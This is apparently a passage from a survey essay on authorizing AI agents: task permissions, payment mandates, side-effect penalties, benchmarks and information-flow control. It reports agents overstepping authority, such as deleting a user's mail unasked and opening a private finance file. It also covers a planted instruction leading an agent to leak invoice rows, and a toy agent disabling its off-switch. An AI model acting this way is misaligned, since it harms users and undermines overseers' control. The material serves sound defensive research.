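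That check can take a lot of computation. With n users and k steps there are nᵏ possible assignments, or 262,144 in this example. The problem is NP-hard even if every rule is a separation of duty, so no known method is fast in every case. But the rules in the last column depend only on which steps share a person. A program can therefore go through the 203 ways of grouping six steps and test whether it can match each group to a different authorized user. The number of groupings depends on the number of steps, which is usually small, and not on the number of users. Karapetyan and Gutin also handle rules that depend on who the person is, and conclude that general-purpose solvers can handle most practical cases.

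### What users approve today

Designers of AI agents have returned to these ideas, though they differ on what the user should approve:

| Form | What the user approves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Written plan | A series of steps | Values the agent finds on the way, such as account numbers |
| Task-bound permissions | Certain tools or resources for one task | The order of the calls and often their inputs |
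| Mission | A fixed description of the work | Which calls will carry it out |
| Payment mandate, user present | One exact checkout and its payment | Nothing about the purchase itself |
| Payment mandate, user absent | Limits on a future purchase | Whatever the limits do not settle |

PegasusAI Studio, a platform for scientific computing, asks users to approve a written plan for a workflow before an agent submits the workflow. As with CaMeL's programs, approving the steps does not determine the values that pass through them.

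OpenFGA is a system that stores and checks permissions for other software. Its guide to task-based authorization describes a model close to Thomas and Sandhu's. Agents start with no permissions. When a task begins, the developer's program grants only the permissions the task needs, such as the right to post in one Slack channel. A grant can expire after a set time or number of calls, and developers can stop one agent from using the permissions for another agent's task. But the developer's program has to supply the current call count when it asks OpenFGA to check a permission, and delete the grants when the task ends. Thomas and Sandhu wanted the system to do both automatically because people forget to.

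Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) want to derive permissions from the request itself. OAuth, the common standard for giving a program limited access to an online account, typically grants a type of operation, such as making transfers. Under PAuth, their alternative, a user who asks an agent to send Bob $100 authorizes only that transfer. The user signs nothing extra, so software must work out the permitted operations from ordinary language. This is easy for the transfer to Bob but harder for "pay this month's approved invoices", which names no amounts or accounts.

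A *mission* is a lasting record of a task that involves several services. The user approves it once, and every later permission refers to it. The invoice assistant, for example, needs a bank, an accounting system and an email service, each of which may have its own authorization server. OAuth lets each server grant a narrow permission but has no standard way to represent the task that connects these permissions. Without a mission, the manager may get three separate approval requests, and an auditor may have to match entries in three logs by their timestamps.

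Some developers want to add missions to OAuth, and a newer protocol called AAuth already has them. In AAuth, the agent proposes a mission to a server that represents the user. Once approved, the mission cannot change. Each call carries a hash of the mission's text, a short code that changes if the text does. The hash identifies the task the agent says the call is for, but does not prove that the call serves that task. The bank still applies its own policy to each call.

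Payment mandates are further along. Google has handed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, and released version 0.2, which adds support for purchases with no human present. Mastercard has contributed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, to the alliance's payments work. EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

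AP2 uses one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. A user who will be absent signs open mandates, which only set limits. An open mandate specifies the cryptographic key of the agent that may use it, and should expire as soon as the task allows. The user approves mandates through an interface that no language model controls. Merchants must use ordinary code to check that a purchase is within the limits.

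An agent could still try to use one open mandate for several purchases. AP2 says the agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. But this rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, and AP2 elsewhere treats that agent as a potential attacker. The company that supplies the payment credentials could enforce the rule more reliably, because it has to verify a payment mandate before releasing the credentials.

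### Identical calls with different justifications

*Same Action, Different Justification*, a workshop paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tests whether a gate does better when it has information about how an agent arrived at an action. Each test is a matched pair of runs that end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and inputs. Only one run has a verified chain connecting the action to a real user's request. A defense separates a pair if it allows the justified action and blocks the unjustified one. The benchmark compares five defenses on five families of pairs.

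Keyword filters could not separate any of the pairs because they examine only the action. A language model that also saw the user's input separated the two families in which the input showed whether the user wanted the action, but scored zero on the other three. *Same Action, Different Justification* also reports that three models accessed through commercial interfaces scored near zero when the difference lay in how much authority someone had delegated or in whether the chain of approvals could be verified. Their results on ambiguous requests varied. When the chain could not be verified, the judges usually allowed the action, which is the more dangerous mistake.

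The paper's own defense, Causal-Chain Authorization (CCA), separated all five families, with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds. It checks where the request came from, what authority each delegation passed on, whether the audit record covers the chain and whether the action matches the request. But CCA receives this history as trusted data, and the history is what distinguishes the pairs. The result is good evidence that a gate needs this information, but much weaker evidence that a company could collect it reliably.

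CCA also doesn't check whether the content inside a valid chain is true. If the manager really asked the assistant to pay the cleaning firm, CCA would not catch a false account number in the supplier directory. It doesn't assess evidence of whether a condition has been met either, so it could not enforce an instruction to pay only if the cleaning was finished.

Many agents have none of this information. *SudoBench*, a benchmark of 135 paired scenarios at a fictional consulting firm, uses the same prompt within each pair but reverses who has permission. According to *SudoBench*, the software that runs current agents, such as OpenClaw, does not tell the model what the user or the environment has authority to do.

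### Objections and replies

A fixed list of steps can go out of date once work starts, as critics object, but this is less of a problem for a task approved within limits, because the agent can still choose how to do it.

A harder case is a change that removes the reason for the approval, such as a supplier withdrawing an invoice after the manager has said yes. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) reports that LangChain and the OpenHands toolkit run approved calls without rechecking the approval or the outside facts. It proposes a check at the *commit point*, the last moment when a system can withhold an effect. At least one complete justification must be current at that moment. The justification requires a grant that is still in force, facts that still hold, completed earlier steps, a request that matches the approved effect, and permission for the chosen route.

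The system may not assemble a justification from parts of several incomplete ones. Suppose the manager's approval names the cleaning firm's old account, which has since closed, and a director approved payment to the new account but later withdrew that approval. The manager's approval is still in force and the director's named the right account, but neither currently authorizes payment to the new account, so the system must refuse it.

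Another objection is that a broad task, such as "Deal with this month's suppliers", could authorize almost anything. Limits on recipients, amounts, uses and time can narrow the approval, and the systems above support many of them. But people are tempted to loosen limits for convenience. OpenFGA's guide shows developers how to offer an "always allow this" option, which extends a permission to all of an agent's tasks in later sessions, so the approval no longer applies to a single task. Allowing even one unnecessary recipient can remove much of the protection, as happened in the DelegateGuard tests. Tight limits also take work. By the time the manager has listed every supplier, account and amount, they could have approved the three payments individually. Task approval saves more effort when the same procedure runs every month and the manager can reuse the limits.

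The most serious objection is that an agent can present a harmless plan and then make calls that depart from it, either by mistake or because of planted text. The agent may also have drafted the plan itself. In AP2, the shopping agent prepares the mandate that will limit it, so the user is protected only by reading the mandate carefully before signing, which many users may not do.

Workflow security offers an answer to this objection, but the answer accepts much of it, because none of these systems relies on the plan alone. Clark and Wilson's system checks each use of a program against its list of triples. Thomas and Sandhu's system checks and uses up a permission with each action, and merchants using AP2 verify the exact checkout. The procedure or task determines what is permitted, and checks on individual steps enforce it. If no software compares the agent's calls with the approved plan,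 the agent can abandon the plan and nobody will know until the effects appear.

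## The case for judging effects on the world

A company that asks an assistant to pay its three suppliers cares much more about who ends up with the money than about which tool calls moved it. The assistant could pay an invoice through the bank's payment tool, through the accounting system or with a script it writes. A gate that checks tool calls for unapproved payments has to recognize all three routes and any others the agent finds. One rule about the effect covers every route: no money leaves the account except the approved sums to the three suppliers.

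Reports of real failures also suggest that the danger comes from what an agent changes. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents with coding agents, found that tasks that change something account for the vast majority of severe incidents, while tasks that only read mostly do minor damage. Of the incidents in setup and configuration work, 68.4% did high or critical damage. In 48 incidents the agent cost its user money, usually by reserving more computing resources than the job needed. Those commands passed syntax checks, which examine only a command's form.

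The difficulty is deciding which changes count. The three approved payments are easy to list, but nobody can list everything else the assistant should leave unchanged. Researchers were working on this problem before language-model agents were widely used, and their answers also apply to approval and audit.

### The side-effects problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer writes the reward function, which sets how much each outcome is worth. An agent rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but then has to do the same for everything else the agent could damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) call this the *side-effects problem* in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. The designer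 has to specify what the agent should not do as well as what it should, and cannot foresee everything that needs specifying.

One simple remedy, penalizing anything the agent cannot undo, treats all irreversible effects alike, even though some tasks require them. Making an omelette, for example, requires breaking eggs, but the penalty for breaking an egg is the same as for setting the kitchen on fire. Once the agent has broken an egg, further damage adds no penalty.

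The invoice assistant would have the same problem. Nobody can unsend an email, so the first message to a supplier would incur the full penalty, and the assistant could then email everyone in the company's address book without further penalty.

### Measuring what remains possible

A better penalty has to grow with the damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure damage by how many situations the agent can no longer bring about. They first define how easily an agent can get from one state of the world, x, to another, y:

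R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the journey takes, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount γ is between 0 and 1, so R is 1 if the agent is already at y, smaller if y is far away, and 0 if the agent can never get there. *Relative reachability* then compares the current state, s, with a *baseline* state, s′, which represents how things would have been otherwise:

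d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states, so the penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. States that have become easier to reach don't reduce the penalty.

In a room with three vases, where the only thing that can change is whether each vase is broken, there are eight possible states. Setting γ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple, because then only whether a state is reachable matters. With all the vases intact, the agent can reach all eight states.

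| Vases broken | States still reachable | Penalty for irreversibility | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Under relative reachability, an agent that has to break one vase still has a reason to spare the other two.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaces states with goals in a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of extra goals, which need not include the designer's actual goal. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing.

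Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward for an action becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the ordinary reward for the task. Scale is usually the total of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Suppose the agent could earn 10 points on each of three extra goals after doing nothing, and that some action would lower one of these figures to 4 and raise another to 13. The penalty is 6 + 3 = 9 and the scale is 30. With λ at 0.67, the value in the main experiments, the action reduces the agent's reward by about 0.2 points.

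Unlike relative reachability, this formula also penalizes gains in the agent's abilities. Turner and colleagues wanted designers to remain able to correct the agent. An agent that avoids being switched off breaks nothing and becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would permit this. An office assistant can similarly gain power without damaging any records by giving itself administrator rights.

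The extra goals in the experiments were random and contained no information about what the agent's designers wanted, but in one test five of them were enough to produce careful behavior. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that goals tend to depend on the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue some goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers intended.

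With both methods, someone still has to decide which features of the world to include in the description. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, repeat a warning from researcher Stuart Armstrong. If an AI's actions left the Earth slightly out of balance, and this significantly changed the planets' orbits within a billion years, a measure based on displaced mass would rank that change far above the death of everyone on Earth. Naiff and Goel also point out that a penalty on the agent's growing abilities can miss a second program that the agent creates, so a designer also has to count what helpers can do.

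The experiments used gridworlds, board games with a few dozen squares, and the methods don't transfer directly to a company's computers, where nobody can list all the possible states. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed such penalties in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* and judged them promising for some side effects, but found important problems unsolved. Overman and Bayati (2026) have since applied a looser version of the idea to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the attainable-utility formula but replace the Q-values with scores from other models or simple tests, and adjust λ as the agent works.

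### Compared with what?

An auditor who wants to know what an agent changed needs a baseline too. Three are common, and each rewards a different kind of bad behavior:

| Baseline | The world as it would be if... | What it can reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | nothing had changed since the run began | Preventing other people's changes |
| Initial inaction | the agent had done nothing during the whole run | Canceling a good result |
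| Stepwise inaction | the agent had skipped only its latest step | Leaving a mess it could still prevent |

Krakovna and colleagues use a sushi restaurant to show the problem with comparing effects against the starting state. A dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a customer who will eat it. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent designed to preserve the starting state takes the dish away. They call this *interference*. An auditor who compares the ledger before and after the invoice assistant's run could make a related mistake, blaming the assistant for an invoice that a bookkeeper added during the run.

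The 2020 paper tested a method that rewards an agent for remaining able to do some later task, drawn at random. In a world without chance events, the version with an initial-inaction baseline gives an agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues counted unwanted acts per game:

| Added reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Pushes a box into a corner | Traps boxes while collecting two coins |
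|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reversibility reward worked only where the agent could finish without taking an irreversible step. These results come from exact calculations, which ran out of memory on a board with three coins. An approximate version could handle that board, but the agent using it still trapped a box about once per game.

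An inaction baseline avoids blaming the agent for what other people do, but it leaves open whether to imagine the agent idle for one step or for the whole run. This question in the side-effects literature parallels the dispute between calls and tasks.

### The door

Turner and colleagues chose the stepwise baseline, under which an agent is penalized once for each action, when it acts, and never for doing nothing. But this baseline can miss delayed effects, which are common. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so comparing with the previous step shows no difference.

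Their own off-switch test shows how large the error can be. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and the only extra goal is to stay on. With the discount used in their experiments, the agent can expect 250 points if it disables the switch at the first step. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next and expect 249. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is only 1, although the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have lost it far more points.

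The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. The system predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for a while, and compares this with what would happen if the agent did nothing from the start of that step. The falling vase then counts against the agent as soon as the agent lets go of it.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues showed that the repair is incomplete. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door after going out.

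Under stepwise accounting with rollouts, the system predicts that the vase will break if the agent opens the door and then does nothing, so it penalizes the agent for the vase when the door is opened. At the next step, the agent is outside and the vase is still whole. The system again predicts that the vase will break if the agent does nothing, because the door would stay open. A broken vase is now the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away, and closing the door does not reduce the earlier penalty.

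Under initial accounting, the comparison is with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact. If the agent walks away, the vase breaks and the agent pays. If it closes the door, the vase survives as it would have in the baseline. Call the penalty for a broken vase 1 and ignore everything else:

| What the agent does | Total under stepwise accounting | Total under initial accounting |
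|---|---|---|
| Opens the door and leaves it open | 1 | 1 |
| Opens the door and closes it | 1 | 0 |

The stepwise agent has no reason to close the door, because it has already paid for the damage.

Office work often requires temporary access that must later be removed. Suppose the invoice assistant has to share a folder with the caterer for a few minutes to collect a missing document. A gate might approve the sharing because the task needs it. If the assistant then forgets to end the sharing, the gate has no further call to refuse, just as the agent in Nikolaou and colleagues' example made no forbidden call when it forgot an incident ticket. Comparing the folder's permissions with what they would have been without the run would reveal the omission.

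### When whole-run accounting goes wrong

Comparing the whole run with inaction can also lead an agent to cancel its own earlier effect, which is called *offsetting*. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the agent does nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. It therefore scores best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt. The equivalent in the invoice run would be to pay the caterer, get credit for the payment and then recall the money to restore the company's balance.

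Closing the door is also offsetting, but in that case the user wants it. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that whether offsetting is desirable depends on the task. Rescuing the vase was the purpose of its task, while opening the door was only a means of reaching the store. Stepwise accounting discourages both kinds of offsetting, while initial accounting allows both. They suggest using initial accounting and changing the task's reward so that the agent earns it for as long as the vase is safe, rather than for lifting the vase. The system then needs information about the task's purpose, which no measure of change can supply.

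Naiff and Goel think a designer may want an agent to undo its temporary changes soon afterwards, but they warn against reversing old changes, because other people may have made decisions based on them. If the assistant found in December that it had misread an instruction in March, recalling nine months of payments could do more harm than the original mistake.

Stepwise accounting can also misjudge actions that make sense only together. Turner once asked how an agent could build a self-driving car to take someone to work if each of the car's movements were penalized separately from the rest of the plan. The question comes from a list of criteria for grading impact penalties. Turner no longer endorses grading them that way, but the problem is real. The intended result is modest, one person getting to work, but the agent would be penalized for thousands of movements because each differs from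 standing still.

Doing nothing isn't always a sensible comparison either. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car in the middle of a curve, which would crash if it did nothing. Similarly, if the assistant stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, someone may pay it again.

It is possible to charge for each step and still judge the run as a whole. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that charges the agent for the change in its distance from the baseline. If dₜ is the distance at step t, the charge for the next step is γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ. With no discounting (γ = 1) and a run that starts at the baseline, the intermediate terms cancel:

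(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_T₋₁) = d_T

When an agent opens a door, it receives a penalty for the resulting difference, and closing the door cancels that penalty. The total penalty therefore depends only on the state at the end of the run. Returning the rescued vase to the belt also cancels the penalty for rescuing it, so this penalty doesn't solve the problem of unwanted offsetting.

### Scoring what an office agent changed

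Research on language-model agents has mostly replaced these general measures with a list of permitted changes for each task. This avoids having to define impact, but someone has to write the list. SABENCH, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies the goal and, separately, the changes that the user has authorized. Every request is harmless, but the surroundings contain a trap:

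| Trap | Example request | Unauthorized change | Runs with collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | Forwarding one without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | Also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request for a packet | Replying to an older or similar email | 7.8% |
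| Cascade | Move a review meeting to 11 a.m. | Sending new invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

*Collateral damage* here means any change outside the authorization, whether or not it hurts anyone. If W is the set of changes the agent successfully made and A is the set it was allowed to make, the collateral damage is W \ A, the changes in W that are not in A. A also includes one bookkeeping change, marking an email as read when the agent has dealt with it.

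Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, the agents met the goal 89.2% of the time and caused collateral damage in 15.2% of runs. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% caused collateral damage. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, where the right response is to ask a question, so the benchmark sets no goal and automatically counts it as met. These tasks account for 192 of the 252 runs that combined a met goal with collateral damage. On tasks with a clear request, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does what was asked and also does something extra.

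The models differed much more in collateral damage than in success. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%), but DeepSeek V3.2 caused collateral damage in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

SABENCH's scoring program takes every successful change from the trace, replays the changes to test the goal, and then compares each one with the authorization. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives two main reasons for doing this instead of examining only the final state of the mailbox, calendar and tickets. The first is that a test of the goal looks for the requested result and ignores whatever else happened. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint. Four of the 11 models answered it and also commented on a linked ticket, and a test that looked only for the answer would have passed all four.

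The other reason is that an acceptable final state can come from a guess. If an agent forwards one of Alice's two emails without asking, a checker may find a forwarded email with the right subject and record a success, even though the agent didn't know which email the user meant. The trace also records changes that cancel out. An agent that deletes a meeting and then restores it leaves the calendar as it was, but the guests may have received two confusing messages.

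SABENCH judges effects but relies on the record of calls to find them, and its results don't support looking at outcomes alone.

The benchmark's list of authorized changes is also open to dispute. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 changes without seeing its verdicts. They reached a clear majority on only 78, and that majority agreed with the benchmark on 72. If only changes visible outside the organization count, the rate of collateral damage falls from 15.2% to 7.6%. Telling agents to ask before they contacted outsiders or changed anything the user had not named cut collateral damage by 52% to 71% in three models, but the share of goals completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

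### Violations that harm nobody

Many people who favor judging effects really want to judge harm, which seems sensible because harm is the reason to worry about agents. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents for "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless task but also deletes unrelated files, corrupts data or weakens access controls. Someone who sees only the completed task may never notice the damage.

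But an agent can exceed its authority without doing any such damage. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user, Emily, who asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent suggests some, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. The deleted messages were advertisements, so she has lost nothing of value, but she asked for advice and the agent made the decision for her.

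Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, to test how often this happens. They collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions, and developed them into 286 tasks. For each task they specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it, and one or more actions outside the user's authorization. Those actions were technically possible in the test environment, but the agent could always complete the task without exceeding its authorization. They ran four models on every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total.

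The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate was almost the same among completed runs, at 19.1%, so completing a task was no sign that an agent had stayed within its authority. More reasoning barely changed the rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. The tasks all derive from known failures, so 19.2% isn't an estimate for everyday use. The benchmark also covers only violations specified in advance, and may have missed others.

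To isolate the effect of harm, Zhang and colleagues built 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and in 20.8% when it would not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). This doesn't prove that the rates are equal, and one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, overstepped significantly less often when harm would follow. But agents clearly committed violations in both kinds of task. Across the full benchmark, tasks without direct harm accounted for 36.6% of all violations, which a rule that checks only for direct harm would miss.

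In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% when an attacker had planted instructions. They overstepped in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. The link with consulting the user is only a correlation, because the agents chose when to ask.

These results count against judging harm, but much less against judging effects. Deleting Emily's advertisements was a change in the world, and a rule that compared all changes with the authorized ones would have caught it. But that rule needs a list of authorized changes, and in Emily's case the list can only come from the task she set, because the state of a mailbox doesn't show whether its owner wanted advice or action.

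Reads are harder to judge by their effects. In one AuthorizationBench task, the user wanted the quarter's target figure and told the agent to look in its workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace and opened a private finance file. SABENCH does not count reads, so it would have recorded no collateral damage. An auditor could count the read as a disclosure, because the file's contents went to the model, but would need the tool-call record to know it had happened.

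## How permitted steps add up to a forbidden outcome

Suppose the agent that opened a private finance file while looking for the quarterly target had permission both to read the file and to email someone outside the company. It could then send the file to that person, which would do more damage than opening it, and each call would pass its check. Defenders of the tool call and defenders of the task disagree about whether checks on single calls, however good, can prevent such results.

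Whether a gate can stop permitted steps from producing a forbidden outcome depends on how the steps combine. Amounts can add up until they pass a limit, which a gate with a counter can prevent. Private data can travel through several permitted steps to an outside recipient, and a gate that tracks data can prevent most of these leaks if the company accepts some false alarms. An agent can also reveal a secret through what it chooses to do, even if no message contains the secret, and this kind of leak can escape any monitor that looks at one run at a time. Such combinations often arise by accident, but people also construct them deliberately. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites research in which harmful sequences of individually harmless calls usually succeeded.

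### Amounts that accumulate

In the invoice run, the manager allowed at most $500 per payment and $1,000 in total. Suppose the company approves three invoices for $400 each next month. Every payment is below $500, so a check applied to each payment separately allows all three, and the company pays $1,200, which is $200 over the total limit.

A running counter prevents this. It starts at zero, and the gate allows a payment of x dollars only if x ≤ 500 and the counter plus x is at most 1,000. After allowing a payment, the gate adds x to the counter.

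| Payment | Within the $500 limit? | Counter before | Counter if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $400 | Yes | $0 | $400 | Allow |
| Second $400 | Yes | $400 | $800 | Allow |
| Third $400 | Yes | $800 | $1,200 | Refuse |

As with AGENTCAP's permits, the decision now depends on earlier calls, so this is no longer strictly a local check. The gate enforces the total without assessing the task. It blocks the payment to the third supplier even if that supplier is the one threatening to stop deliveries, because the other two payments came first.

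Designers have to decide when to count a payment against a cumulative limit. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate whose grants can limit both the amount of each call and the cumulative amount. The gate charges the grant before the payment goes out, so a payment that the bank later rejects may still use up part of the budget. If the gate can't read the amount, the request does not satisfy the grant. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) instead logs an effect only when the tool reports success. If a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, a total computed from that log would omit it, and the agent might pay again. To prevent this, *APPA* proposes comparing the log with outside records, or giving each operation a unique key so that the receiving system ignores repeats. For payments, charging early is safer because an error uses up budget rather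 than risking a duplicate payment.

The counter also has to cover everyone who can spend. AGATE's limits apply to each grant separately, so two agents with $1,000 grants can spend $2,000 between them. Even with a shared $1,000 limit, if $400 is already spent and two agents read the counter at the same moment, each can spend another $400 and bring the total to $1,200. To prevent this, the gate has to check and update the counter in one indivisible step. Someone must also decide when the counter resets to zero.

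### Privacy budgets

Disclosures also add up, and statisticians have a well-developed way of accounting for them. Suppose a company lets analysts ask for average salaries but never for one person's. An analyst learns that its 20 employees earn $50,000 on average, and that the 19 employees other than Ana earn $49,000 on average. The rule permits both answers, but together they reveal Ana's salary. All 20 employees earn a total of $1,000,000 and the other 19 earn $931,000, so Ana earns $69,000.

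*Differential privacy*, a method dating from 2006, adds random noise to each answer and limits how much the answers can reveal about any one person. Let M be the program that answers questions, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible answers A,

Pr[M(D) ∈ A] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ A].

Including Ana's record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely when ε is 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely when ε is 1.

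If an analyst asks k questions, the total loss is at most the sum of the individual losses, ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k. An organization can therefore set a *privacy budget*, subtract each answer's loss from it and refuse further questions when it runs out. A budget of 1 allows ten questions at 0.1 each. With more refined accounting, the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the same budget allows more of them, but there is a small probability that the guarantee fails.

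The arithmetic is the same as for the payments and has the same weakness. Two analysts with a budget of 1 each can pool their answers and learn as much as one analyst with a budget of 2.

An email from an agent comes with no such figure. Its text is exact, and nobody can calculate beforehand how much a paragraph reveals about a particular person. A counter for an agent's disclosures has to use a cruder measure, but even that can help. Pandey and colleagues gave agents a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited amount of disclosure over the whole run, and every action was acceptable by itself. They ran each agent 60 times under each of three conditions:

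| Guard | Qwen3-30B exceeded the consent | Gemma-4 exceeded the consent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 runs | 0 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the stated purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Adds up disclosures and refuses any beyond the limit | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The cumulative guard also blocked none of the 120 control runs in which the agent had done nothing wrong. Its success is unsurprising because it enforces the same limit that the experiment measured. The purpose guard's failure is more informative. A designer might have expected checking each action's purpose to help, but the drop from 22 to 20 is well within chance. Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, which shows that not every model will do so when it has the opportunity. Both models are small, and the task was synthetic.

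### Following data to its destination

A counter does not help when the problem is where the data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file, report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and only the file's history shows that sending it breaks the user's rule.

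*Taint tracking* supplies that history. Software attaches a label to data at its source and copies the label to everything derived from that data. *Information-flow control* then uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies both to AI agents in Fides, a Microsoft system.

Fides uses two kinds of label. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Suppose the manager and the bookkeeper may read the invoice rows, while the manager and the auditor may read a letter from the auditor. If the agent writes a note based on both, only someone entitled to read both sources may read the note:

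{manager, bookkeeper} ∩ {manager, auditor} = {manager}

The note is also untrusted if either source is. As in CaMeL, ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. One rule allows a message only if every recipient is a permitted reader. Another allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it.

These rules would stop report.csv from reaching the auditor, but they would also block the summary totals, because the totals come from the same rows. Someone therefore has to declare that adding up the rows makes the result safe to send. Security researchers call this deliberate relaxation of a label *declassification*. Hossain and colleagues' monitor handles this case by comparing the user's rule with how the agent produced the file.

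The timing of the check also matters. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. A gate that checks only the labels on what the agent has already read will allow the call, because none of those labels is confidential. Their system, APPA, adds the label the call is expected to pick up before deciding whether to allow it.

### What Fides stops and what it costs

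Labels work well for tracking data through ordinary software, because the code shows which inputs go into which output. A language model's output, however, may depend on anything in its context. Fides therefore treats the output as depending on everything there, so after one untrusted email it labels every later payment untrusted.

Fides, like CaMeL, limits the damage by keeping restricted data in variables that the planning model cannot see. A separate model without tools reads them and can give the planner a constrained answer, such as yes or no to "does this email ask for a meeting?" A single yes or no leaves almost no room for a planted instruction, so an operator may decide to let the planner act on it.

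Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent running GPT-4o without policy checks, and none succeeded when the checks were on. The policy checks stopped the attacks for the basic agent as well as for Fides. Fides's variables matter for how much legitimate work gets through:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
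|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Most of these losses are false alarms. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Fides blocks this because it cannot distinguish a file the user trusts from one an attacker has altered. In the travel tasks, checks did not lower the basic agent's completion rate, and Fides did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's o1 used them better, which raised completion in travel to 68%, and newer models may do better still.

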